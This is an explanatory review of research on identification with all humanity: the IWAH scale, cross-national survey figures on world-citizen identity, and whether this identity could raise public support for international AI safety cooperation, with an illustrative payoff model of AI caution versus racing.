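# Identification with humanity and support for international AI safety cooperation

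## What is identification with humanity, and why might it matter for AI safety?

Identification with humanity is a sense of belonging to, and caring about, all people as a group. People can feel it while also being attached to a nation, religion or family, and some feel it much more strongly than others. Psychologists are increasingly interested in it because climate change, pandemics and refugee crises call for joint action by many countries. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may call for joint action too, since an accident or misuse in one country could hurt people in many others. Identification with humanity might therefore matter for AI safety if people who feel it want their governments to cooperate on AI safety, and if their support affects what governments agree to.

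Identification with humanity predicts some kinds of global cooperation, but hardly anyone has tested whether it predicts support for cooperation on AI. *Superordinate identities and self-transcendent emotions* (Wlodarczyk, Méndez and colleagues, 2022) summarizes earlier studies in which people who identified more with humanity cared more about human rights and global problems, accepted refugees more readily and gave more support to international charities. *Global human identification* (Hackett and Hamer, 2023), which introduced thirteen new papers on the subject, listed migration, COVID-19, the environment and international cooperation as world problems, but did not list AI.

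The study closest to a direct test is *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), which surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries. Respondents with more internationalist attitudes more strongly preferred international over national AI rules. But internationalism is an opinion about policy, that one's country should work with others on shared problems even if that means giving up some sovereignty. A person can hold that opinion out of national self-interest, without feeling much for humanity.

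### How people come to treat a group as "us"

Two theories explain why feeling part of a group might change what people want from their governments. Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed social identity theory in the 1970s, and Turner and colleagues extended it into self-categorization theory in the 1980s.

The starting point was an experiment with deliberately meaningless groups. *Social Identity Theory and Self-categorization Theory* (Hornsey, 2008) describes how participants guessed the number of dots on a page, and experimenters then told them that they were "overestimators" or "underestimators". In another version, a coin flip decided the group. Each participant divided points, sometimes worth money, between other participants, knowing only which group each one belonged to. Nobody could gain personally from the division, and the groups had no past or future. Participants still tended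 to give more to their own group, although fairness also influenced them.

*An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979) reports several results that bear on cooperation between countries. When participants chose rewards for two members of their own group (the ingroup), they came closer to the choice that gave the pair the largest total. They gave less to two members of the other group (the outgroup), although giving more would have taken nothing from the ingroup. In a later experiment, Turner had participants divide rewards between themselves and a stranger, and they kept relatively less when the stranger was an ingroup member. People also often cared more about widening the gap between the groups than about getting the most for their own.

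Critics suspected that participants were only doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. Tajfel and Turner replied that few participants had guessed the hypothesis, and those few did not always act in line with it. That reply seems reasonable, but it leaves open how far the results of a dot-estimation experiment apply to nations.

Tajfel and Turner's own explanation is roughly that people sort themselves and others into categories and make some of those categories part of their self-image. They call this part of the self-image social identity. Because people want to think well of themselves, they want their groups to compare well with other groups, so they favor their own.

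Turner's later theory also explains which group matters to a person at a given moment. She can think of herself at three levels, as a unique individual, as a member of one group of people set against others, or as a human being. As one level becomes more salient, meaning more active in her mind, the others become less so. Which level becomes salient depends on how readily she uses a category and how well it seems to fit the situation. Nationality is an obvious fit for a football match between France and Brazil, but may not be for a photograph of the Earth from space. Once a category is salient, she sees herself more as a typical member of it and takes its norms as a guide to what she should think and do.

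A superordinate identity is membership of a large group that contains smaller ones, and humanity is the broadest such group of people. *Unpacking all-inclusive superordinate categories* (Carmona, Guerra and colleagues, 2022) describes the hopeful inference that if people move from "us and them" to a wider "we", they will extend the favoritism they used to keep for their own group to the former outsiders. If so, an American who thinks of people in China as fellow humans should give their losses more weight than one who thinks of them only as citizens of a rival state.

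Ingroup favoritism may not extend to eight billion strangers. Tajfel and Turner thought that people get a positive identity largely by comparing their group with a relevant outgroup, and humanity has no outgroup made of people. The dot experiments therefore can't show whether favoritism extends that far, so researchers have to measure it directly.

The idea of human fellowship is older than either theory. Alfred Adler described a "community feeling", which *Community Feeling and Narcissism as Two Opposite Phenomena* presents as a fairly stable disposition to seek the common good, including the good of future generations. Adler and Abraham Maslow both held that fully mature people care about all of humanity. In *All Humanity Is My Ingroup*, McFarland, Webb and Brown (2012) started from that idea to develop a questionnaire, the Identification With All Humanity (IWAH) scale.

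The two traditions differ somewhat, in that Adler treats the feeling as a lasting part of a person's character, while Turner treats it as something a situation can make more or less prominent. McFarland's definition, quoted in *Can science fiction engagement predict identification with all humanity?* (Wu, Zhou and Zhang, 2022), fits both views. It combines love and concern for all people with "a regarding of all other human beings as part of one's ingroup".

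### Why AI safety can be a global public good

A global public good benefits people everywhere, whether or not they helped pay for it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard two-part test from economics, which requires that one country's use of the good leaves no less for the others and that no country can be shut out. A stable climate passes both parts. Ocean fish fail the first, because a fish that one fleet catches is gone for the rest, and a satellite network fails the second, because its owner can refuse access.

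AI safety is, at least in part, a global public good. If a country makes its developers spend an extra six months testing a powerful system before release, that country bears the delay and the expense, while every country benefits from the lower chance of a disaster that spreads across borders. Each government is therefore tempted to free-ride by letting others take the precautions. In the 2024 Venice statement, quoted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, scientists from China and the West argued that the global nature of the risks makes it necessary to treat AI safety as a global public good.

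An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Countries A and B each choose between caution and racing ahead. A country that chooses caution loses 6 points, but its caution also gives both countries 4 points each. The last column shows how A values each outcome if it cares about B's payoff three quarters as much as its own.

| A's choice | B's choice | A's payoff | B's payoff | A's payoff plus ¾ of B's |
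|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | Caution | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Caution | Race | −2 | 4 | 1 |
| Race | Caution | 4 | −2 | 2.5 |
| Race | Race | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If A considers only its own payoff, racing is better whatever B does, because 4 beats 2 when B is cautious and 0 beats −2 when B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 0, even though each would get 2 if both were cautious. In the last column, caution is better for A whatever B does, since 3.5 beats 2.5 and 1 beats 0.

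Let c be what a country gives up by being cautious, b the benefit to each country, and w the weight A puts on B's payoff. A's caution changes A's own payoff by b − c and B's payoff by b, so caution is the better choice for A when w is greater than (c − b)/b, which is one half with these numbers. This threshold falls as the number of countries rises, provided that A cares about all of them. With five countries, each gaining 4, A would lose a net 2 by being cautious and the other four would gain 16 in total, so any weight above one eighth would be enough. This is one reason to think that identifying with humanity might matter more than friendliness toward a single partner.

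The weight can also be negative. Some of Tajfel's participants wanted the widest gap between the groups, and a country that thinks like them would judge outcomes by its own payoff minus the other's. By that measure, caution makes A worse off by 6 whatever B does.

Caring isn't the only way out, though. Both countries prefer 2 to 0, so two entirely selfish governments would sign a treaty that required caution of both, as long as each could check on the other. Even where checking is imperfect, a modest amount of caring helps. Suppose that A would keep to the treaty, that B might secretly race, and that without a treaty both would race. A selfish A should sign only if the chance of B cheating is below 50%. If A gives B's payoff a weight of one quarter, which is too little to make A cautious on its own, it should sign at anything up to about 71%. (Part of that increase comes from A taking some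 comfort in B's gain from cheating, which is perhaps a lot to ask of real voters.)

Blomquist and colleagues also discuss ways that real AI policy differs from the table. A very powerful state may gain so much from safety that it pays for it alone, whatever others do. In the example, this would happen if A's own benefit were larger than the cost of 6, and A would then need no concern for anyone else. Safety work can also overlap with work that makes AI systems more capable, so a government that shares a safety technique might also give its rival an advantage. This would raise the cost of cooperating above what the table assumes.

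### From a feeling to an agreement

The table treats each country as a single person with one set of concerns. In practice, citizens are the ones who identify with humanity, while governments decide whether to cooperate. The argument that identity could help with AI safety therefore needs four steps: people identify with humanity, this leads them to support international cooperation on AI, their support puts pressure on their governments, and that pressure leads governments to reach agreements they would not otherwise have reached. Any link between these steps can fail even if the others hold.

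Someone who cares about all of humanity may see little reason for international cooperation on AI safety if they don't think AI is dangerous. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as riskier put more emphasis on safety over innovation, so perceived risk probably helps explain any link between identity and policy support. Caring about humanity could even lead people to oppose strict limits. A person who expects AI to reduce poverty may think a slowdown would harm the world's poor, and Blomquist and colleagues themselves warn that safety requirements should not unduly hold back development.

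Wlodarczyk and colleagues note that openness to experience and empathy correlate with identification with humanity. If those traits also make people favor international rules, identification with humanity and policy support would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

Policy support may then fail to put pressure on governments. People can tell a pollster that they want international rules without ever voting on the issue. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that public preferences increasingly shape the options that elected officials can credibly pursue. Yet they also found that US policy, which emphasizes innovation and market-led governance, fits poorly with what US respondents wanted, so either the pressure is still weak or it takes a long time to work.

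The last link depends on other countries. Strong public pressure in Germany does not commit the US or China, and Blomquist and colleagues point out that the gap between countries that build the most advanced AI and those that mainly use it leaves cooperation on safety to a few key decision-makers. Agreements can also come about for strategic reasons, without this chain. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI discussions with China could happen only because the US was ahead.

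### What cooperation on AI safety could mean

International AI safety cooperation covers joint action by states that ranges from cheap to very demanding:

- Through an incident channel, governments warn one another when an AI system has caused, or nearly caused, harm that could cross a border.
- In a shared scientific assessment, experts from many countries set out what they know about the risks, as more than 90 of them did for the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).
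- Joint safety research lets even competitors pool certain findings, much as Boeing and Airbus do on aviation safety, a comparison from *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).
- A network of government institutes brings together the technical staff who work on AI safety, and New America's *To Achieve Global AI Cooperation, We Need Multidisciplinary Dialogues* (2024) describes the first meeting of one in November 2024.
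- Coordination through the United Nations would give its scientific panel on AI a guiding role, as *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends.
- Under a framework convention, states would agree on general principles and then negotiate protocols on particular dangers, which is the plan in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*.
- An agreed slowdown would hold back development until scientists broadly agree that it is safe to continue, as one speaker urged in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*.
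- Binding limits would forbid or cap certain kinds of AI development and let inspectors check that each state complies.

The payoff example suggests that identification with humanity should matter more for some of these than for others. A government gives up little by agreeing to an incident channel, so self-interest may be enough to justify it. Binding limits could mean giving up a military or economic lead, so concern for people abroad should matter most there. A survey question about "international rules" in general would not capture this difference. Even Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, the best available, asked people to choose only between national and international regulation, and did not vary how much their country would have to do or give up under international regulation.

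## How is identification with humanity measured, and how common is it?

Surveys have found that anywhere from 17% to 75% of people see themselves as citizens of the world. Much of that gap probably comes from how the questions are worded. Psychologists use a longer questionnaire, the Identification With All Humanity scale (IWAH), which gives a fuller picture of people's identification with humanity but is not much help in estimating how common it is.

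### The nine questions of the IWAH

People answer each of the IWAH's nine questions three times, once about people in their community, once about people in their country, and once about people all over the world. They usually answer on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"). *Efficient Measurement of Global Human Identification and Citizenship*, a German test of the scale, reprints all nine. The table paraphrases them and shows how later researchers have usually grouped them.

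| Item | What people rate for each group | Usual grouping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How close they feel to its members | Belonging |
| 2 | How often they say "we" about it | Belonging |
| 3 | How much they have in common with it | Belonging |
| 4 | How far they think of its members as "family" | Belonging |
| 5 | How much they identify with it, meaning feel part of it, love it and have concern for it | Both |
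| 6 | How much they care when bad things happen to its members | Concern |
| 7 | How much they want to be a responsible citizen of it | Concern |
| 8 | How much they believe in being loyal to it | Concern |
| 9 | How much they want to help its members when they are in need | Concern |

People might overstate how much they identify with humanity to look good. *In search of the super-humane (those who identify with all of humanity)* (Jarrett, 2012) describes several findings that make this less likely. Close friends and relatives had a good idea of a person's score. Members of Human Rights Watch and of Church World Service, a relief organization, scored particularly high, and high scorers valued American and Afghan lives more equally. Scores were also stable over ten weeks.

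McFarland and colleagues also found that the scale predicted humanitarian concern even after accounting for related traits such as empathy, moral reasoning and low ethnocentrism. This partly answers the worry that identification with humanity is only empathy, although other traits could still explain the result.

### Raw and adjusted scores

The simplest score, called the raw score, is the average (or sum) of a person's answers about all humanity. Many researchers also calculate an adjusted score, sometimes called the "pure" score. *The role of early intergroup experiences for identification with all humanity* describes the procedure. Researchers use a regression to predict each person's average for humanity from their averages for the other groups, then subtract the prediction from the actual average and express the difference in standard deviations.

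Suppose that Ana and Ben both average 3.5 for all humanity, but that Ben feels much closer to his community and country than Ana does to hers. Suppose also that the regression in their sample comes out as

predicted humanity score = 1.0 + 0.2 × community + 0.4 × country

and that the differences between actual and predicted scores have a standard deviation of 0.6. (All of these numbers are invented.)

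| | Community | Country | Humanity (raw score) | Predicted | Difference | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.6 | +0.9 | +1.5 |
| Ben | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 3.8 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

Ana's adjusted score is well above average because she rates humanity higher than most people who are as lukewarm about their community and country as she is. Ben's is below average because people who feel as warmly about their community and country as he does usually rate humanity a bit higher.

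The adjustment is useful because some people pick high numbers for every group, out of general warmth or habit, and a researcher could mistake this for a special feeling about humanity. But it also gives Ben a lower score than Ana only because he is more attached to his community and country, even though they both report feeling the same about humanity.

The adjusted scores always average zero in the sample used for the regression, however strongly its members identify with humanity, so they can't show how common that identification is. The regression also makes the scores uncorrelated with national identification, so a study that reports only adjusted scores can't show whether identifying with one's country conflicts with identifying with humanity.

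Studies also differ in which other identifications they adjust for. *Sense of country* left out the community answers and adjusted only for national identification, so its scores aren't quite comparable with scores adjusted for both.

*Beyond Sacrificial Harm* used the adjusted score to examine how identification with humanity relates to utilitarian moral views. The score correlated at .33 with impartial beneficence, roughly the view that we should care about everyone's welfare equally, and at −.19 with the view that harming some people to benefit more people can be right. A correlation of .33 is low enough that many people could hold the impartial view without feeling much for humanity, or the reverse. The paper treats identification with humanity as an emotional disposition more than a moral position.

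### One feeling or two?

McFarland and colleagues originally treated all nine items as measures of one thing. Their factor analysis, which sorts questions into groups whose answers rise and fall together, had put all nine in a single group. Later researchers mostly found two groups. Reysen and Hackett (2016), in *Further Examination of the Factor Structure and Validity*, found them in three separate samples. One group reflects the helping, responsibility and loyalty that Adler and Maslow wrote about, and the other resembles the questions that social identity researchers use to measure belonging.

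Other researchers prefer the labels "self-investment" and "self-definition", or "concern" and "bond". *Perceived parenting and identification with all humanity* reports that answers to items 1 to 4 usually correlate with each other, as do answers to items 6 to 9, while item 5 correlates with both sets. This is unsurprising, since item 5 combines feeling part of a group, loving it and having concern for it in a single question.

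Researchers have not settled how many groups the scale's items form. In a Chinese sample, *Can science fiction engagement predict identification with all humanity?* found that a single group fit the answers satisfactorily. *Identification with all humanity* (2020) tested the scale on 1,930 students in the US, Poland, France, Mexico and Chile. It found two groups that correlate strongly, so a model that places both under one general feeling fit well. *Efficient Measurement* found that three groups fit its German answers best, with caring (items 6 and 9) separate from moral values (items 7 and 8).

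People who score high on one part of the scale tend to score high on the others, so the distinction between the parts matters little to a researcher who only wants to know roughly who identifies more with humanity. It matters more when the researcher uses the scale to predict something. Reysen and Hackett found that the helping and loyalty items accounted for much of the scale's link with prosocial values.

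McFarland and Hornsby (2015), in *An analysis of five measures of global human identification*, reached a similar result in two studies. The first compared the IWAH with the Psychological Sense of Global Community scale. The two overlapped substantially, but each helped predict humanitarian concerns that the other did not fully account for. The second study added a measure of world citizenship and a question about global poverty. The IWAH's concern items were the most consistent predictor overall. World citizenship correlated with every humanitarian concern, but did not improve prediction beyond the other two scales.

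The concern items may predict outcomes well because they partly overlap with those outcomes. Item 9 is about wanting to help people in need anywhere in the world, so it is almost certain to correlate with a measure of willingness to help refugees or famine victims.

Someone who feels no particular bond with strangers abroad but believes that everyone has a duty to feed the hungry would give high answers to items 6 and 9. If she also donates, a study that used the full scale would count her as evidence that identification with humanity leads to donations, although she doesn't feel especially part of humanity. The high scores of aid workers have the same weakness as evidence, since people who join a relief organization presumably want to help.

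Results for the belonging items alone are more informative, because calling all people "we" is not itself a form of help. Measuring what people do with real money also helps, because it at least rules out the possibility that they are only answering consistently. For AI, none of the nine items resembles support for inspecting data centers, but item 7, about being a responsible citizen of the world, is close to the general opinion that countries should work together. A link between the full scale and support for AI agreements could therefore arise partly because the scale also measures internationalism.

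### Can one question replace nine?

A long questionnaire is hard to fit into a survey about something else, such as AI policy. *Efficient Measurement* therefore tested whether a single question would be enough. In June and July 2021, 1,369 people who matched the German population on age, gender, income, education and region answered online. The study also collected English data but excluded them because some participants had accidentally seen slightly different wording.

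The test compared two candidates, item 5 of the IWAH and a World Values Survey question that asks whether people agree with "I see myself as a world citizen". The researchers built a statistical model around each candidate and calculated how much of the variation in the other items it explained, after setting aside random noise.

| | Item 5 of the IWAH | World-citizen question |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (share of the variation in answers that is not noise) | .82 | .61 |
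| Share of the non-random variation it accounts for in each of the other items | 64–93% | 52–81% |

Both single questions also correlated with personality, well-being and memories of parents' behavior about as strongly as the full scale did. One question therefore seems good enough for studies of large groups, and item 5 is the better of the two. But item 5 combines belonging and concern, so it can't measure them separately. The paper recommends four items (2, 5, 8 and 9) for researchers who need separate measures, and the full scale for assessing individuals.

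These results come only from Germany, during a pandemic, when global connections were unusually visible. They also cover only the plain world-citizen question. Several polls instead ask whether people feel *more* like world citizens than like citizens of their own country, and the German data don't show whether this version would work as well.

The German answers also give a rough idea of how strongly people in one rich country identify with humanity. On item 5 and four others, the most common answer about all humanity was the middle one. Germans apparently accept the duties of belonging to humanity more readily than the feeling of belonging. They found it easiest to endorse loyalty to humankind and responsible world citizenship, and hardest to say "we" about everyone or to think of them as family.

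### Students in 45 countries

Most research on identification with humanity comes from Western countries. In *Beyond WEIRD societies*, Hamer, Penczek and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this by studying students in 45 countries, including Ghana, Kazakhstan, Peru and Japan. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) They collected the data online in 2022 and 2023.

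Students in three groups answered eight questions based on the IWAH. The researchers randomly chose whether a student's questions were about "all humanity" (3,275 students), "citizens of the world" (3,214) or "people all over the world" (3,318). A fourth group did not get these questions. Of the 14,866 students who took part, the researchers excluded 1,547 who failed attention checks and 3,512 without complete answers about identification, most of whom were presumably in the fourth group, which left 9,807 students.

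Averages can be meaningfully compared between countries only if the questions work the same way in each. If "family" were a stronger word in one language than in another, for example, equally attached people would give different answers. Hamer and colleagues therefore tested for scalar invariance, which roughly means that in every country the same items group together, each item is equally strongly related to the underlying feeling, and people with the same strength of feeling give the same average answer to each item. All three versions of the scale passed in all the national samples.

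On average, students identified moderately with humanity under each wording. Country accounted for 18% of the variation in answers about "all humanity", 15% for "citizens of the world" and 11% for "people all over the world", so most of the variation was between students in the same country. Hamer and colleagues call the differences between countries relatively small, which may slightly understate them for "all humanity".

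India, South Africa and Ghana had the highest scores under all three wordings ("people all over the world", "all humanity" and "citizens of the world"). The order of the other countries depended on the wording. Italian students were in the top group only for "people all over the world", and American students were in the bottom group only for that wording. Students from mainland China were in neither the top nor the bottom group for any of the three.

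Hamer and colleagues found that identification was stronger in countries with strong loyalty to family and close groups, in countries with traditional values, and in countries focused on economic and physical security. They had predicted the opposite in all three cases. In further analyses, for which they had made no predictions, identification was also stronger in poorer, more unequal and less globalized countries. Each standardized coefficient is the expected difference in identification, in standard deviations, between countries that are one standard deviation apart on that feature.

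| Feature of the country | All humanity | Citizens of the world | People all over the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people living on less than $6.85 a day | .38 | .35 | .25 |
| Income per person (GDP per capita) | −.21 | −.22 | −.13 |
| Overall globalization | −.23 | −.23 | −.12 |
| Share of residents born abroad | −.16 | −.19 | −.15 |

Hamer and colleagues offer several explanations. Shared hardship may make people more aware of what they have in common. Young people who hope to emigrate may like to think of themselves as belonging everywhere. Philosophies such as Ubuntu, which holds that a person is a person through other people, may encourage a wide sense of "we" in many African countries, and India has put a lot of effort into global citizenship education. In richer countries, resentment of globalization and immigration may weaken identification with humanity. These explanations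 are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results. Each row of the table also comes from a separate analysis, and because poor countries differ from rich ones in many ways, nobody can tell from these data which difference matters.

The sample was 69% women, and the average age was 24. The gender imbalance probably had little effect on the results, because women scored only slightly higher than men on two of the wordings and about the same on "all humanity". Using students is a bigger problem, since students in Uganda are presumably a much more select group than students in the Netherlands.

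Hamer and colleagues reply that student samples tend to rank countries in the same order as national samples. They also cite a 35-country project by Liu and colleagues, which surveyed adults in the community on a related measure. Nigeria and the Philippines scored near the top, and Finland, the Netherlands, Germany and Sweden scored near the bottom. This evidence supports the ranking of countries fairly well, but it doesn't show what share of Indian or American adults identify with humanity.

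The example of Ana and Ben illustrates another difficulty. Because each student rated only one group, Hamer and colleagues could not calculate adjusted scores. If students in some countries pick high numbers for any group, they would appear to identify strongly with humanity. Checks for scalar invariance might not catch this, because a habit that raises every answer equally has the same effect on scores as a stronger feeling. All the items are also worded so that agreeing raises the score. Hamer and colleagues defend this on the grounds that reversed items cause their own problems in comparisons between countries. The surprising link with loyalty to family and close groups could arise because people in some countries rate every group highly, or because close ties really do widen into broader ones.

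Identification with humanity seems to be weaker in rich and globalized countries, which build much of the most advanced AI. If this pattern is real, it is slightly discouraging for AI safety.

### How many people call themselves world citizens?

Polls of the general public usually rely on a single question, and its wording makes a very large difference.

In the World Values Survey, an interviewer reads out several statements about how people see themselves, including "I see myself as a world citizen", and people can agree with as many as they like. IHSN's *World Values Survey 2010-2014, Wave 6* (2021), a catalog entry for the data, lists 83,823 valid answers to this question. Of these, 31.5% were "strongly agree" and 43.9% were "agree", about 75% in total. The total was 78% in an earlier file with data up to 2008, according to IHSN's *i see myself as a world citizen (g019)* (2013).

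Both figures count answers without correcting for population, and they cover different sets of countries, so the difference between them doesn't show a trend. But the broad result doesn't depend on a few large samples. Hamer and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 58 countries in which most people saw themselves as world citizens in all but Morocco, Russia and Egypt.

Global Nation, an organization that promotes international cooperation, uses a harder version of the question. Every year it has the polling company Ipsos ask people whether they consider themselves more a citizen of the world than of the country they live in. For *At its darkest hour, is internationalism back?* (2026), Ipsos surveyed 22,029 adults under 75 in 31 countries, mostly in February and March 2026. About four in ten agreed, about three in ten disagreed, and roughly three in ten did neither.

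Global Nation gives the 2025 figure as a third. *Global Solidarity in 2025* (Hope, 2025), its briefing from that year, put it at 31%. A difference in weighting may explain the gap. Agreement rose by between six and nine percentage points in a year. It rose in every generation, and most among Gen Z (people born from 1997 on), from about three in ten to almost four in ten.

The previous year, *Global Solidarity Report 2025* (Hope and Damluji, 2025) had described a decline as remarkable and troubling, since such attitudes usually change slowly. On the identity question, agreement fell only from about 32% to 31%. Hope reports this as a fall of 2.9%, which is relative to the share who had agreed the year before. Even with perfectly random samples, chance alone could move a figure like this by about one percentage point between years.

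The 2026 rise is too large for that explanation. Agreement also rose in 24 of the 31 countries on all three of Global Nation's statements, which cover identity, taxes for global problems and enforcement by international bodies. Global Nation sees this at least partly as a backlash against recent US foreign policy, including trade wars and threats toward Greenland and Canada. That may be right, but the survey did not ask people for their reasons. A change in who joins the online panels is also worth ruling out, because it could move answers to every question the same way in nearly every group.

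The global figure is also not fully representative of the world. Global Nation gives each middle-income country a weight of 6% and each high-income country 1.1%, because the middle-income countries in the survey have larger populations on average. For these weights to add up to 100%, about 13 middle-income countries must supply nearly four fifths of the result. In nearly all of those countries, the online sample is more urban than the population and reflects its more "connected" part. People with more education agree more often, so these samples probably push the figure up. The survey includes no low-income countries, which may push the figure down if the pattern among students holds for adults in those countries.

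The weighting also means that US opinion has very little effect on the headline figure. A 20-percentage-point rise in American agreement would raise the global figure by about 0.2 points. China's weight is larger, at 6%, but its sample is one of the urban ones. According to Global Nation, agreement fell on at least one of the three statements in seven countries, six of which it names, including China but not the US. India, however, reached 57% on the identity question, up 14 (presumably percentage points), which was the largest rise in the survey, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Survey finds rising support for global solidarity and cooperation* (2026).

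An older poll for the BBC shows most directly how much the wording matters, because it used two different questions to compare world and national identity. GlobeScan (2016) interviewed 20,823 adults in 21 countries by telephone or in person. In 18 countries, it asked whether people saw themselves more as global citizens than as citizens of their country, and 51% agreed. In China, 71% did, but that sample came from 18 cities with 14% of the country's adults. In 19 countries, GlobeScan also asked people to choose their most important identity from a list of five, and 17% chose world citizen, while 52% chose citizen of their country.

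In Nigeria, the most striking case, 73% agreed that they were more global citizens than Nigerian citizens, yet 68% chose Nigerian citizenship as their most important identity. If the same people answered both questions, at least 41% gave both answers. Perhaps they understood "more a global citizen" as a statement about how open or modern they were, or tended to agree with whatever the interviewer read out. In either case, agreeing with the statement doesn't reliably mean that someone puts the world before their country.

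| Question | Must people choose between world and nation? | Survey | Share giving the "world" answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I see myself as a world citizen" | No | World Values Survey, 2010–2014 | 75% |
| More a global citizen than a citizen of one's country | Partly, since they can agree or disagree | GlobeScan, 18 countries | 51% |
| More a citizen of the world than of one's country | Partly, since they can agree or disagree | Global Nation, 31 countries | About 40% |
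| Most important of five identities | Yes | GlobeScan, 19 countries | 17% |

The surveys differ in countries, years and methods, so the exact gaps between their results mean little. But the order of the results makes sense, since most people will call themselves citizens of the world if they don't have to choose that identity over another, and few put it first when they can pick only one.

In Global Nation's 2026 survey, nearly two thirds of respondents agreed that international bodies should have the right to enforce solutions to certain problems, such as pollution, but only four in ten felt more like world citizens than national ones. So at least around a quarter supported enforcement without agreeing with the identity statement. The survey didn't cover AI, but the result suggests that people can accept international rules without putting the world above their country.

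In the previous section's payoff example, someone who truly puts the world first would easily give people abroad enough weight to make caution worthwhile, but many people who put their country first might too. A person could also agree with "I see myself as a world citizen" while giving foreigners almost no weight. The share of people who care enough about people abroad to accept an AI agreement that requires sacrifices could therefore be well above 17% and well below 75%, and none of these surveys measured it. The parallel answers in the IWAH come closest because they show how a person rates humanity next to her own country, but they don't measure how much she would give up.

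## How stable is it, and can events or AI itself strengthen it?

Identification with humanity can be stable in one sense while changing in another. If a crisis lowered everyone's IWAH score by half a point, the population's average would fall, but people would keep their ranks. How salient humanity is to a person also changes from moment to moment, and for most of the day people aren't thinking about it. Turner's theory is mainly about these changes in salience.

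The difference matters for AI safety because a campaign for an international agreement would need the average to rise and stay high. Stable ranks would only help campaigners decide whom to approach first. A rise after a short video would be of little use if it faded before people voted.

### Ranks and averages during the pandemic

McFarland and colleagues found that scores were stable over ten weeks, but their participants may not have experienced anything dramatic in that time. *Superordinate identities and self-transcendent emotions* provides a harder test, from the COVID-19 pandemic. In Spain, 179 people completed the IWAH in September 2020 and again in November, as did 224 in Chile. The epidemic worsened in both countries in between, with the share of occupied intensive care beds rising from 17% to 26% in Spain and from 39% to 76% in Chile.

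People's rankings on identification with humanity mostly held from September to November. The published standard deviations imply that scores in the two months correlated at about .80 in Spain and .64 in Chile. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, whichever of two randomly chosen Spaniards scored higher in September had about an 80% chance of scoring higher again in November. In Chile the chance was about 72%, and it would be 50% if rankings were completely unstable. The same calculation for identification with one's country gives correlations of about .77 in Spain and .72 in Chile, so identification with humanity doesn't seem much less stable than identification with the nation.

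The averages fell slightly.

| Average score (1–5) | Spain, September | Spain, November | Chile, September | Chile, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 3.72 | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.39 |
| Country | 3.20 | 3.13 | 3.43 | 3.31 |
| Humanity, all items | 3.27 | 3.20 | 3.07 | 2.96 |
| Humanity, belonging items | 2.50 | 2.51 | 2.64 | 2.62 |
| Humanity, concern items | 4.01 | 3.89 | 3.57 | 3.35 |

The falls in the full humanity score were a little over a tenth of a standard deviation and came from the concern items. People felt as much a part of humanity as before, but cared slightly less about it. Wlodarczyk and colleagues think that people had grown tired of the pandemic and turned to problems closer to home, as often happens a few weeks after a disaster. The steady community scores fit that explanation. However, identification with the country fell by about as much as identification with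 humanity (in Spain that fall could be due to chance), so people did not simply shift their identification from humanity to their country.

The study also has no measurements from before the pandemic or from its first months, so it can't show whether COVID-19 initially strengthened identification with humanity. It shows only that identification was slowly declining half a year later.

A smaller comparison from China has an earlier baseline. In *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind*, Wang and Peng (2023) mention unpublished data from 137 Chinese people who answered on January 8, 2020, and 182 who answered on June 14. National identification was 0.61 standard deviations higher in June, while the raw score for humanity showed no clear change. The humanity score minus the national score was 0.37 standard deviations lower in June. This drop mainly reflected stronger identification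 with China, but on its own it could be mistaken for weaker identification with humanity. The two samples probably contained different people, so the changes may have other explanations.

A pandemic is one of the clearest examples of a shared global threat, but neither comparison found that it raised identification with humanity. A common danger doesn't seem to be enough on its own to raise it, though averages can still change, as the average answer to Global Nation's world-citizen question did between 2025 and 2026.

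### Upbringing and early contact with other groups

If adults keep their rank relative to one another in identification with humanity, something earlier in life may have set it. Adler thought that spoiling a child, or treating it coldly or too harshly, would stunt its community feeling. Maslow thought that only people who had felt safe as children would identify with the human race. One theory of prejudice traces authoritarianism to harsh parenting and a preference for group hierarchy to cold parenting. Because both attitudes go with weaker identification with humanity, McFarland and colleagues suspected that punishment and a lack of affection in childhood weaken it.

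General parenting style explains little of how strongly people identify with humanity. *Perceived parenting and identification with all humanity* (Hagel, Trutzenberg and Eid, 2022) surveyed 1,517 people in Germany and 1,539 in England about how their parents had treated them up to age 16. Memories of good parenting accounted for 4.1% to 7% of the differences in identification with humanity. In England, two kinds of bad parenting also went with slightly stronger identification, which none of the theories predicts.

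Parents' outlook on the world may matter more. How strongly participants saw their parents as global citizens accounted for about a third of the variation in how strongly they saw themselves that way. This is a large effect for this kind of study, but people may partly project their own outlook onto their parents, and the two questions are very similar.

Contact with other groups may also strengthen identification with humanity. Hamer and McFarland (2023), in *The role of early intergroup experiences for identification with all humanity*, asked 313 US students and a representative sample of 1,000 Poles about their experiences in childhood and adolescence. These included growing up among different kinds of people, having friends from other groups, helping or being helped by them, and experiences that had led people to see others as individuals or as fellow humans. People who remembered more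 of these experiences identified more with humanity, even after the researchers accounted for empathy, openness to experience, ethnocentrism and several other traits.

Hamer and McFarland chose these experiences partly from biographies. Raphael Lemkin, who coined the word "genocide", and Irena Sendler, who led the rescue of hundreds of Jewish children from the Warsaw ghetto, both grew up or went to school among people of different backgrounds. Biographies are useful for suggesting which experiences might matter, but they are a poor way to test this, because millions of other people in interwar Poland also grew up among several ethnic groups and did nothing comparable.

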